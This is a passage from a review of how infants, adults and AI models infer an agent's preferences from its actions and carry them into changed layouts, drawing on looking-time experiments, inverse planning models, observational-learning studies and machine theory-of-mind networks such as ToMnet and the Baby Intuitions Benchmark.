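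The changes are also fairly modest. A wall moves, a leg stops working, or a treatment becomes less effective, but the old and new environments usually share the same list of states and actions. The main exception is a one-shot transfer that Gui and Doshi tried from the ant to the half-cheetah, which has a different body and state description. The transfer reached 84% of the expert's score, which is promising for a much larger change.

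After the program receives the learned reward, it also gets to practise in the new environment, by training a new policy through trial and error or planning from thousands of episodes recorded there. This suits a robot that has to do a job, but a driver has to predict which way the car ahead will turn at a closed road without any practice.

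## Do infants expect an agent to keep its preference when things move?

An infant might see someone reach for a cup on a table one day and find the cup on a shelf the next. The infant then has only the earlier reach to help predict what the person will do. Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look.

### What longer looking means

In a typical experiment, an infant sees the same event repeatedly until it loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. A common rule is to stop when looking time over three trials in a row falls to half of what it was on the first three. The experimenter then changes the scene and shows two test events, one that fits the expectation the infant is thought to have and one that violates it. Each trial usually lasts until the infant looks away for two seconds. If infants look longer at the event that violates the expectation,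 the experimenter concludes that it surprised them because they expected something else.

Infants also look longer at anything visually new, so a careful experimenter makes the surprising event look at least as familiar as the expected one, and preferably more so.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 2.1 seconds or 0.29 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results may be missing from the literature, though only one of two statistical tests found signs of this. Correcting for it reduces the effect to 0.17 or 0.23 standard deviations. The effect is therefore real but small, and a single infant's looking time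 shows very little.

### Two toys that swap places

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1998. An infant watches a hand reach for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, until the infant habituates. The toys then swap places. In one test event the hand reaches for the bear along a new path, and in the other it reaches for the ball along the old path.

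This is the hall with the swapped doors, and the two observers again make opposite predictions:

| | Old toy, new path | New toy, old path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observer who copies the movement | surprising | expected |
| Observer who infers a preference | expected | surprising |

Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the old path to the new toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. In *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) found the same effect in nine-month-olds with a cartoon fish in place of the hand. The 24 infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the fish went to the new toy and 7.30 seconds when it went to the old one, and 19 of them showed this difference.

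Woodward also replaced the arm with a rod of about the same size. Nine-month-olds who saw the rod touch the toy did not show the pattern, and neither did six-month-olds who saw a mechanical claw grasp it. Seeing repeated contact with a toy was therefore not enough to create the expectation.

As in the hall, an infant could also pass this test by learning only a habit, such as "this hand goes to the bear".

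### Why three-month-olds need more than one layout

Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves, look equally long at both of Woodward's test events. Perhaps they don't see reaching as having a goal. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) suggest instead, in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, that the infants see two possible goals. A person who always reaches for the bear on the left may want the bear, or may want whatever is on the left. These two goals correspond to the café reward and the left-door reward. An infant who finds both equally plausible has no reason to be more surprised by one test event than the other.

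If this is right, more varied layouts should help. Woo and colleagues showed three groups of three-month-olds different reaches before the test, with these average looking times in seconds:

| What the actor reached for before the test | Test: different object | Test: different place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same object in the same place | 22.00 | 22.02 |
| Same object in two places | 13.21 | 9.52 |
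| Two objects in the same place | 7.33 | 13.23 |

Infants who saw the actor reach in only one layout did not expect the actor to keep to either the object or the place. Those who saw two layouts expected the actor to keep to whichever had stayed constant. In their test, the object stood in a third place where the actor had never reached, so they were applying what they had learned to a new layout. In another experiment, the actor moved to the middle of the room and had to reach along a new path. Infants who had seen him reach to one place still expected him to reach there, so they had learned more than the movement of his arm.

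The first group took part in a laboratory, and the others took part over video calls, with different actors. The difference between the first two groups was only just statistically significant. The contrast between the second and third groups is more convincing because both took part online.

On this account, one layout is enough for older infants because they already assume that people reach for objects rather than places. Psychologists disagree about where that assumption comes from. Three-month-olds pass Woodward's test after a few minutes of picking up toys with Velcro "sticky mittens", which suggests that infants learn about other people's reaching from their own. However, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, point out that the mittens may help by letting infants see what touching an object causes, rather than through the movement itself.

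### When the barrier disappears

Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995) changed the obstacles and left the goal where it was. Twelve-month-olds watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the first circle either jumped as before or went straight to the other one. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path never. Liu (2021) sums up such findings by saying that infants expect an agent to go around an obstacle, and to go directly to its goal when there is none.

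This resembles the mazes in which the walls move and the goals stay put. The infant has to plan a new route for the agent and assume that the agent would rather not move more than necessary, but it doesn't have to track where the goal has gone. The original route also has to make sense. In reviewing this research, *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (Hernik and Southgate, 2012) notes that if the agent takes a detour when nothing is in the way, infants form no expectation about what it will do next.

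Even three-month-olds can pass a version of this test. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed them a person reaching over a barrier to touch a ball, which lit up on contact. Once the barrier was gone, the infants expected the person to reach straight for the ball. They did not expect this if the hand had stopped short of the ball and the ball had lit up by itself.

### A ranking inferred from effort

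Infants don't need to work out how much an agent wants something in either the swapped-toy or the missing-barrier test. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants can work this out, in three experiments with 80 ten-month-olds.

In the first, a cartoon agent faced barriers of different heights on its way to a square or a triangle. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one, and jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a high one. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the agent acts only when the reward is greater than the effort, the square is worth between 1 and 2 units and the triangle between 2 and 3. The observer in the hall used the same reasoning to estimate the library's value to the agent, by moving the café farther away until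 the agent switched.

The agent then stood on level ground, halfway between the square and the triangle. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and the third used gaps of different widths, to check that infants weren't just responding to the height of the jump. Infants again looked longer when the agent chose the square, by 3.9 seconds in the second experiment and 5.6 seconds in the third.

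The agent had approached each target equally often and for equally long, so an infant who had learned only where the agent usually goes would not have expected it to choose one target over the other. The infants must have inferred the agent's ranking of the targets from its effort, and they carried that ranking over to a scene without obstacles. Liu and colleagues also compared several computer models of what infants might be doing, and only the one that represented effort as well as reward could account for both these results and the earlier ones with swapped toys and barriers.

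But the infants needed only a ranking, because both targets were equally easy to reach in the test. A harder test would put the triangle behind the medium barrier and leave the square in the open. With the effort values above, the triangle is worth at most 1 after subtracting effort, while the square is worth at least 1, so the agent should choose the square. An infant who knew only that the agent prefers triangles would wrongly expect it to choose the triangle.

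### When the agent had no alternative

Infants often fail the toy test if they first see the agent with only one toy. They watch the agent approach that toy repeatedly, but when a second toy appears, they don't seem to expect the agent to stay with the first. Hernik and Southgate list such failures at ages from 3.5 to 12.5 months.

The usual explanation is that the infants are being sensible, because going to a bear when there is only a bear doesn't show that the agent prefers bears to balls. Before seeing the agent choose, an observer who considers all rankings equally likely should think there is a 50% chance that the agent prefers the bear to the ball.

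Hernik and Southgate suspected that the infants hadn't seen the approach as having a goal, because a block could slide towards a toy for any reason. They therefore gave nine-month-olds a better clue that the block had a goal. One group saw a red block detour around a wall to reach the only toy, and a control group saw it follow the same curved path with no wall. A second toy then appeared, and the first toy moved to the other side.

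| | Looking time, new toy | Looking time, old toy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detour around a wall | 10.8 s | 7.4 s |
| Same path, no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s |
| Short wall | 7.6 s | 9.7 s |

Only the first group looked reliably longer when the block went to the new toy. These infants knew no more than the others about whether the block liked the new toy, so missing information about preferences can't by itself explain the earlier failures. They may, however, have learned from the detour that the old toy was worth some effort to the block. The groups had only 16 infants each, and the first experiment excluded another 19, so the result needs repeating.

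An observer learns more from seeing an agent choose between two toys than from seeing it approach a single toy. Suppose the agent picks a car over a telephone, and a ball then replaces the telephone. Three possible rankings of the toys put the car above the telephone, and two of those also put the car above the ball. If the rankings are equally likely, the agent is twice as likely to prefer the car as the ball. Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020), in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, found that 14-month-olds expect an agent to prefer the same toy over a new one, even when the toys are partly hidden and the infants have to work out which is which by elimination.

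The control experiment by Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues had a stranger result. Infants who had seen the agent with only one toy looked much longer when it later chose that toy (15.4 seconds) than when it chose the other (6.6 seconds). The researchers suggest that these infants expected to learn something about the toy that had just come out of hiding, but the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data. Longer looking is weaker evidence for any particular expectation if it can be explained in either direction, so it matters whether experimenters predicted the direction in advance. Liu and colleagues did in their second and third experiments, but not in their first.

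### Where infants look before the agent arrives

These studies measure looking time after the agent has acted. An infant could recognise that an action doesn't fit a preference without having predicted the action that does. To find out what infants predict, Daum and colleagues hid the middle of the fish's route behind a disc and tracked where infants looked before the fish reappeared.

After the toys swapped places, only 6 of the 24 nine-month-olds looked ahead towards the old toy, although 19 of the same infants looked longer afterwards when the fish went to the new one. A second experiment compared several ages:

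| Age | Looked ahead to the old toy | Looked ahead to the old location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | 25% | 48% |
| 12 months | 27% | 42% |
| 2 years | 42% | 40% |
| 3 years | 58% | 27% |
| Adults | 59% | 15% |

Until about age three, then, children's eye movements fit the copier better than the reward inferrer. The exact age of the change is uncertain because the percentages come from 24 participants per age group, with two trials each.

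Other researchers had reported that 11-month-old infants look ahead to the old goal. *The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later study in several laboratories failed to repeat that result. The infants in that later study seemed to anticipate the path instead.

Daum and colleagues speculate that the two measures reflect separate brain systems, one that processes what an object is and another that processes where it is. A simpler possibility is that prediction is harder. To look ahead correctly, an infant has to remember the goal, find its new position and work out the route before the fish reappears. To be surprised afterwards, the infant only has to notice that the fish is next to the wrong toy. On either explanation, the looking-time results are better evidence that infants can use a preference they inferred earlier to judge an action than that they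 can use it to predict one.

### A different person, a different day

Infants often don't extend one person's goal to somebody else, according to Sirois and colleagues' review of earlier work. This is reasonable, since one person's liking for bears is weak evidence that someone else likes them. If infants had merely learned that the bear gets picked up, they would expect anyone to pick it up.

There is much less evidence about a change of room or a long delay. In the experiments above, the toys and barriers move but the stage stays the same, and the test follows within minutes. Woo and colleagues tested 21 infants in two sessions on different days, with the same actor but different toys. What infants learned about places in the first session had no detectable effect on the second. But only 11 of them saw the session in which the actor had a clear goal first, so a weak memory could easily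 have gone undetected.

### Are infants only associating the hand with the toy?

Many psychologists doubt that infants infer anything about what an agent wants. After an infant has seen a hand on a bear ten times, a hand on a ball is a new combination, and that alone might hold the infant's attention. The association between hand and bear would also persist after the toys swap places, because it is tied to the toy and not to its location.

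Woodward replies that an association of this kind should form whenever something repeatedly touches a toy, but it doesn't form with a rod or a claw. Guajardo and Woodward, in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, found that 7- and 12-month-olds who passed the test with a bare hand failed it when a glove covered the hand. In a study by Woo and colleagues, three-month-olds also formed no expectation when an actor let his hand fall on the toy without watching it.

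These controls are less decisive than they look, because infants see bare hands pick things up all day and may have learned more about hands than about rods or gloves. A simple link between agent and object doesn't explain the results of experiments that hold that pairing constant. Gergely and colleagues' circle ended up beside the same target in both test events. Hernik and Southgate's block touched the same toy by the same path with or without the wall. Liu and colleagues' agent reached both targets equally often. In each case, infants responded to whether the movement made sense.

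A more sophisticated learning account could still explain these cases. *What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014) argues that "action understanding" is a mixture of different association and prediction mechanisms. Sirois and colleagues cite a 2021 computer model that learned to look ahead to goals from the statistics of events, without a built-in concept of a goal. An infant might similarly learn that things go straight unless something blocks them. If it learned enough such rules, it would make the same predictions in most new layouts as an infant with a reward model, and only unusual layouts could distinguish the two.

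Sirois and colleagues also challenge the basic finding. In Woodward's test, the new toy is always in the old place, so the effects of toy and place can't be separated. They showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old and new toy with old and new path. Average looking times were between 5.3 and 5.8 seconds for every combination (leaving out five infants who may never have habituated), and the toy had no effect. The infants tended to look to the side where the hand had gone before. Seven teams then analysed how the infants' pupils had widened, a possible sign of surprise. Two teams found nothing, and the other five disagreed about the pattern.

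This is a fair criticism of the design but a weak test of the effect. If infants' looking times for two events correlate at 0.5, a comparison with 30 infants would detect an average-sized effect of 0.29 only about a third of the time. Sirois and colleagues also showed each event just once and started the hand between the toys instead of at one side.

Kunin and colleagues answered part of the objection with a much larger sample. If surprise were only a reaction to visual novelty, the same factors should affect how infants react to visual novelty and to unexpected events. But infants who habituated faster reacted more to visual novelty and no more to unexpected events, while younger infants showed the reverse pattern. This distinguishes surprise from a reaction to novelty, but it can't show whether infants are reacting to a violated preference or a violated association, because neither is a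 purely visual change.

Most of the pooled studies are also small. The largest group, with 336 infants, comes from a 2023 project that also compared infants with neural networks. A large replication can overturn an established result, as one did for the related claim that infants prefer characters who help others. In *Infants’ social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories reported on 567 infants. Of those who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49% preferred the helper, which is no better than chance. That experiment didn't test whether infants attribute goals. A study of the same size that swapped the toys and used all four combinations of toy and path could show whether Woodward's result depends on the toy.

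## Do adults carry over a reward model or a habit of prediction?

Adults, unlike infants, can say which goal they think an agent has and how sure they are. Researchers can compare these answers with the numbers that different models produce, which helps distinguish an observer with a reward model from one who only has a habit of predicting a particular action.

### Running a planner backwards

The main model of these judgements is inverse planning, in which the observer asks which goals would make a roughly rational planner act as the agent did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express it with Bayes' rule:

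P(goal | actions, layout) ∝ P(actions | goal, layout) × P(goal | layout)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible the goal was to begin with. A planner computes the term before it, which is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way in this layout. The agent receives a small penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, and its policy is soft-optimal.

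In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot cross a grid towards one of three marked goals, with a wall in the way. When the wall was solid, the dot had to go around it to reach either goal A in the upper corner or goal B in the lower corner, so people thought A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The dot's path was the same in both cases, so people must have considered the routes it could have taken.

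Baker and colleagues compared four models across three tasks. People judged the dot's current goal, its goal at an earlier point on a path they had seen in full, or the path it would take from a new starting point. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements.

| Model of the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
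| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Only the last task asked for predictions beyond the path people had watched. The 23 participants saw up to four complete paths and then rated whether the agent would go straight to its goal from a different starting point or pass through a particular spot first. If the agent had repeatedly gone out of its way to visit that spot, people expected it to do so again, and they became more confident with each example.

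The model with changing goals performed best in the first two tasks but did badly here. It treats a detour as a change of mind, so it gives no reason to expect the same detour next time. To predict the agent's behaviour, an observer has to assume that something about the agent stays the same.

However, this was a weak test of transfer. The walls and the final goal stayed where they were, and the experimenters told participants that the agent and the environment were the same. A participant who had learned only that the agent goes past a certain spot and then to the triangle could have done just as well.

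Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already given a formula for the harder case, where the layout changes too:

P(new path | old path, both layouts) = Σ P(new path | goal, new layout) × P(goal | old path, old layout)

The sum is over possible goals, so the observer's uncertainty about the goal carries over along with the goal. Suppose an observer in the hall thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent loves the café and a 10% chance that it loves the library. If the agent favours the better door by 90 to 1, the observer should expect it to go right in layout 2 with a probability of 0.9 × 90/91 + 0.1 × 1/91, or about 89%.

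In the study, 16 adults predicted a mouse's path to some cheese, and only the mouse's starting point changed. The layout stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test whether adults carry over a reward model or a habit of prediction to a new one. The study moved an obstacle only in a simulation, where the model reproduced infants' reactions to a missing barrier.

### Keeping the reward and recalculating the cost

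Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call a closely related idea the naive utility calculus. It holds that people expect others to choose the option whose reward most exceeds its cost. According to research cited by Liu and Spelke (2016), children reason this way by age five.

Separating cost from reward helps with transfer because much of the cost depends on the layout, while the reward depends on the agent. Suppose each step costs 1, and an agent walks five steps to a café instead of two steps to a library. The café must be worth at least 3 more to the agent than the library. If the café is now four steps away and the library is still two, the extra cost is only 2, so the observer can predict that the agent will choose the café. If the café is nine steps away and the library is one, the extra cost is 8, and the observer can't tell which the agent will choose.

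### Predicting a predator in new surroundings

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) did change the layout. Participants moved a robot around a grid of hexagons, collecting coins and avoiding a monster that liked only one of three things: trees, red ground or the robot. Each game took place in a different environment, but the monster's preference stayed the same.

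In experiment 1, 150 people predicted the monster's moves before seeing them, with a bonus for correct predictions. After each game, they rated how much the monster liked or disliked each of the three things. Their predictions were far better than chance whichever thing the monster liked, and improved within games and from one game to the next. All but one participant rated the monster's preferences more accurately than someone who had learned nothing would have.

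Wise and colleagues designed the environments so that simple rules would often fail. In one example, the layout forces a monster that likes trees to first move away from them, across red ground. An observer who expects the monster to keep going the same way will be wrong when it turns towards the trees, and one who judges by what it walks on will wrongly conclude that it likes red ground.

They then tested which model best matched people's predictions. The policy-learning models predicted the monster's next move from the directions it had been moving. The simplest predicted that it would repeat its last move, and the most sophisticated also gave some weight to neighbouring directions. The goal-inference model computed the monster's best route from its preference and the current layout. It fitted people's predictions much better than the policy-learning models did.

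A mixture of the two fitted better still:

score = W × (goal-inference score) + (1 − W) × (policy-learning score)

The average W was 0.87, so people's predictions depended mostly on goals. Goal inference alone was the best model for the largest number of participants.

W is the weight on goal inference in the model's formula, and a value of 0.87 doesn't mean that people reason about goals 87% of the time. In layout 2 of the hall, goal inference gives the right door a score of 1 and the left door 0, while policy learning does the opposite, so the mixture gives 0.87 to the right and 0.13 to the left. The model converts these scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule as a soft-optimal agent, which gives a 68% chance of predicting "right".

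### What the predator game leaves open

Wise and colleagues told participants that one of the three features guided the monster and that they would face the same monster in every environment, so participants didn't have to infer either fact. In the hall, this would be like telling the observer that the agent likes either the café or the library and will go on liking it. The observer would then have no need to consider the left-door reward discussed earlier. The experiment therefore shows that adults can apply a preference in a new layout when they have good reason to think it still holds, but not whether they would assume this without being told.

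The model comparison is also limited evidence of how people predicted the monster's moves. The researchers gave the goal-inference model the monster's true preference, so it didn't infer anything. Its predictions were the monster's best moves, so anyone who predicted the monster well would match them, whatever method they used. The model also had the true preference from the first move, while people had to learn it, so some of the weight on policy learning may reflect early uncertainty about the goal rather than copying.

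The policy-learning models were weak alternatives because they didn't use the monster's location, so they couldn't learn even that it turned left at a particular wall. A stronger alternative would have been a habit tied to objects, such as "it goes to the trees". Since the monster valued only one thing, and valued it equally in every game, this habit and a full reward model would usually predict the same moves. The comparison that produced the 0.87 was also exploratory, though Wise and colleagues had predicted in advance that goal inference would outperform policy learning.

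People's improvement from game to game may have come from knowledge of the monster that they carried over, or from getting better at the game itself, for example at working out routes on a hexagonal grid. A control group that met a monster with a new preference in each game would help separate these explanations, because practice would improve their predictions too but knowledge of the previous monster wouldn't. The most direct measure of carry-over would be accuracy on the first move of a new game, before anyone has seen the monster act there.

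Wise and colleagues also compared models of how people worked out the monster's preference. Their hypothesis-testing model uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to preferences that make the monster's moves likely. Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm, finds a preference that would lead the monster to encounter trees, red ground and the robot as often as it actually did. The hypothesis-testing model came closest to people's ratings, but it explained only about 9% of the variation in them (adjusted R² = 0.09). The next best model had an adjusted R² of −0.34, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average rating every time.

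This is a clear win, but over a weak alternative. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that features stay in place, so it couldn't work for the third of participants whose monster was chasing a moving robot. Both methods also infer rewards, so comparing them can't show whether people infer rewards or copy.

### Planning around the predator

Experiment 2 tested whether people use a known preference to decide what to do. Wise and colleagues told 80 participants that the monster liked trees, then let them head for either a rich cluster of coins or a sparser area. In some environments, the monster's route to the trees crossed the rich cluster. Participants headed for that cluster much more often when the route didn't cross it.

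The participants' choices fitted a planner that simulated the monster heading for the trees. A planner that expected random movement was too cautious when the rich area was safe, and one that ignored the monster walked into it when the area was dangerous. This is good evidence that adults can use a preference they know to predict movement in a new layout. But they already knew the preference, so they didn't have to infer it from behaviour elsewhere.

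In one condition of Experiment 3, which had 280 participants, people had to work out the monster's preference for themselves. They spent about as much time among the rich coins as those who had been told it. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough that a difference much above 0.3 is unlikely. Wise and colleagues had expected people who weren't told to be more cautious, and suggest that they may have inferred the preference too quickly for not being told to matter. If so, this condition comes closest to showing the whole process, from watching the monster to planning around it.

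### When a shortcut opens

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested a simpler change of layout. People repeatedly predicted which way someone would travel between work and home, and each time saw the person take the shorter of two routes. Then a shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94% of participants expected the person to take the shortcut. After eight, 86% did, so most adults dropped a prediction that had just been right eight times in a row.

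The fall from 94% to 86% may have happened because the observers got into a habit of predicting the old route, or because they thought the traveller had a habit of taking it. A follow-up with 33 people described the repetitions instead of showing them, and the number of repetitions then had no detectable effect. This fits the first explanation, although the group was small. In another version, the instructions mentioned habits. People then expected the traveller to stick to the old route more often as the repetitions increased, but even after 100 days they put the chance at only about half.

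Adults are more willing to predict habits in other situations. Gershman and colleagues described a new employee whose office door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. He knows this, but all his doors at home open anticlockwise. People predicted which way he would turn the knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). Their average prediction was 41, compared with 83 when his doors at home opened clockwise. In another experiment, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first.

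So an observer who predicts that an agent will repeat itself isn't necessarily just copying its past behavior. The observer knows the employee wants to get into his office, but expects his hand to turn the wrong way. In a test of transfer, this can look like a failure to carry over the preference. It's therefore useful to ask people what the agent wants as well as what it will do, as Wise and colleagues did.

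### Learning from someone with different tastes

If an observer wants the same thing as the agent, copying the agent can look just like understanding it. To separate the two, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had 43 people learn from two agents, one with food tastes similar to their own and one with dissimilar tastes. Participants first learned which foods each agent liked. They then watched each agent choose between slot machines that gave out food, without seeing which food came out. They also sometimes chose a machine for themselves.

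In the hall example, this is like taking the signs off the doors. If you know that the agent loves the café and you see it go left, you can infer that the café is on the left. Copying the agent works if you want coffee too, but if you would rather read, you should go right.

People chose their own best machine about equally often after watching either agent. After watching the dissimilar agent, however, they chose the middle machine less often and their worst machine more often. Copying the dissimilar agent's choices in reverse could explain the first result but not the second, because reversing a ranking of three machines leaves the middle one in the middle. A model that inferred what was in the machines fitted people's choices better than a model that copied, even when the copying model could reverse what it had learned. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex also tracked how good a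 machine was for the agent, even when the agent's tastes were unlike the participant's.

Collette and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, but people inferred where the agent's actions led, having learned its tastes beforehand. The result still matters for transfer, because people used a preference they had learned in one task to interpret behaviour in another. It doesn't show that they would do the same with a preference they had to infer from the agent's movements.

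Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had people watch agents collect coloured gems and then gave them new grids to explore. In one phase, participants knew what each gem was worth but couldn't see where the gems were, only which way each agent went. Of 72 participants, 63 took a path closer to that of the agent whose preferences matched their own. When all the gems were new and of unknown value, 50 and then 55 of the 72 still did so.

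This requires carrying some information about the agents into a new layout, but perhaps not much. A participant could do well by remembering which agent had gone for the best gem earlier and following that agent everywhere, without having to predict where either agent would go.

### When adults copy instead

People don't always rely on inferred goals when they learn from others. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) studied when people switch between copying an agent's actions (imitation) and inferring its goal (emulation). Two groups of 30 people watched an agent choose between slot machines that gave out green, blue and red tokens. Only one colour was valuable at a time, and the agent knew which. Participants saw the proportion of colours in each machine, but had to use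 the agent's choices to work out which colour was valuable.

One of the three machines was always unavailable, and which one it was could change between watching and playing. Suppose the machines contain these proportions:

| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| C | 5% | 75% | 20% |

The agent chooses machine A over machine C once, which it would do only if green were valuable. A then becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses B over C twice. When the participant plays, C is unavailable. An imitator picks B, which the agent has chosen most often, and an emulator picks A, which has the most green tokens.

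Both imitation and emulation influenced people's choices. A model that shifted between the two correctly predicted 76.5% of choices in the first group and 74.9% in the second, when tested on people whose data hadn't been used to fit it. The best imitation-only model predicted about 71% correctly and the best emulation-only model about 68%, although another measure of fit favoured emulation.

People relied more on emulation when the valuable colour changed often, which made the agent's past actions a poor guide, and when the machines' contents made the goal easy to work out. The model's average weight on emulation was then 0.60 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. When the agent's actions were consistent and the machines' contents were more mixed, the weights fell to 0.47 and 0.43. The journal version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*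 (2020), describes this as giving control to whichever strategy is more reliable.

These weights are much lower than the 0.87 in the predator game. The tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison, but a lower weight makes sense because Wise and colleagues changed the environment in every game, so a habit of predicting one direction soon stopped working, and they told people what sort of preference to look for. Adults may have a reward model and still copy when copying has been working well. Their first prediction after an unexpected layout change could then be wrong, even if they could have worked out the right answer.

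### Leaving people to decide whether the preference lasts

In the missing experiment, researchers would change the layout without telling participants whether the agent's preferences are stable, then ask for a prediction before the agent moves. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) does the reverse, reusing the same maps while changing the goals of the agents that people watch. This tests whether people can infer different goals from different paths, but not whether they carry a goal from one map to another.

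A good version would include an agent that likes both the café and the library, since moving the café farther away can distinguish a reward model from a habit of prediction. Participants could also rate how likely the agent is to still want the same things. If their predictions failed to transfer, these ratings would help show whether they had lost track of the preference or had reasonably doubted that it would last. The swapped-toy experiments are a harder test than the predator game in this respect, because infants are never told that preferences are stable.

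## Do artificial observers carry preferences into new layouts?

People come to these experiments with years of practice at watching others, while a program has only what its designers build in and what it learns in training. Its successes and failures can therefore help show what an observer needs to carry a preference into a new layout. Some designers give the program a planner and the assumption that agents pursue goals. Others train a neural network on many agents and let it learn its own way to predict them.

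### A network trained on many agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) took the second approach with a network called ToMnet. It predicts what an agent will do in one grid from what the agent did in others, without having to represent a reward function. Its character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarise the agent. Its mental state net summarises what the agent has done so far in the current grid. Its prediction net takes both summaries and the current position, and gives probabilities for the agent's next move and for the object the agent will end up at.

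The grids had 11 × 11 squares, with walls and four objects in random places. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects, usually with one worth far more than the others, and lost 0.01 for every step. Since everything except the agent's rewards changed from grid to grid, the network could predict well only by finding something about the agent that stayed the same. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the network's summary of each agent to two numbers, the summaries grouped agents by their favourite object, although the network had not been trained to identify preferences.

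In a simpler experiment, the agents had no goals. Each chose its moves with fixed probabilities, so one agent might go left almost every time. ToMnet, trained on these agents, learned to predict that an agent that had gone left would also go left in a new grid. So ToMnet's design doesn't by itself favour the café reward over the left-door reward. The network learns from its training agents which kind of explanation is usually right, and it predicts other kinds of agents less well.

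A third experiment shows why a detour is informative. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the cost of a step to 0.5 for 20% of the agents, which then usually went to whatever was closest. Suppose the other 80% are equally likely to prefer any of the four objects. If an agent walks past nearer objects to reach a distant one, it almost certainly isn't one of the 20%, and the distant object is its favourite. If it goes to the nearest object, there are two explanations:

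Dislikes walking: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Favourite happened to be nearest: 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2

These are equally likely, so the observer has learned much less about what the agent will do when the objects move. ToMnet's predictions fitted this reasoning. After observing one long trip by an agent to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would go to the orange object from anywhere in a new grid. After observing a short trip to a green object, it predicted that the agent would generally take something nearby.

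### Swapped objects as a test for machines

ToMnet's test grids were new, but they came from the same random process as its training grids. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that this makes it hard to tell how flexible an observer is. Their benchmark turns the classic infant experiments into simple overhead animations of shapes moving around a grid.

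The preference task is Woodward's toy test with walking instead of reaching. A program watches an agent go to one of two objects eight times, choosing the same object each time. The agent always starts from the same square, and its preferred object is always in roughly the same area. The two objects then switch places. In the first ending, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the second, it goes to the other object, which is now in the old place. The program's "surprise" at an ending is its largest prediction error on any step, and it gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the second ending. Guessing would score 50%.

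Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on 80% of 28,000 other episodes. In 10,000 of the 28,000, an agent crossed the grid to a single object. In another 10,000, an agent chose consistently between two objects right next to it. A network could therefore learn how agents navigate and that they have preferences, but it had to combine the two for the test. All three networks used a ToMnet-inspired summary of the agent. Two of them predicted the agent's next action, and the third predicted the next frame of the video.

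| Network | Objects swap places | Barrier moves or disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action prediction, steps read separately | 26.3% | 94.0% |
| Action prediction, steps read in sequence | 48.3% | 92.8% |
| Video prediction | 47.6% | 99.2% |

The networks did very well when a barrier changed and badly when the objects swapped. The barrier test has only one object, so a network can pass it by predicting the shortest route to that object, without having learned what the agent likes.

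The two networks that scored about 48% made little use of the agent's history and predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object. The network that scored 26.3% did use the history, but wrongly learned to associate the agent with a place, so its measured surprise was higher for the correct ending in about three pairs out of four. The observer in the hall who describes preferences by position makes the same mistake.

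These failures may not all be failures of transfer. In the two-object training episodes, the objects were so close that the agent made only very short trips, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the networks may have had trouble with the longer trips in the test. One network had also learned the two-object training task much less well than the others.

### Infants watching the same videos

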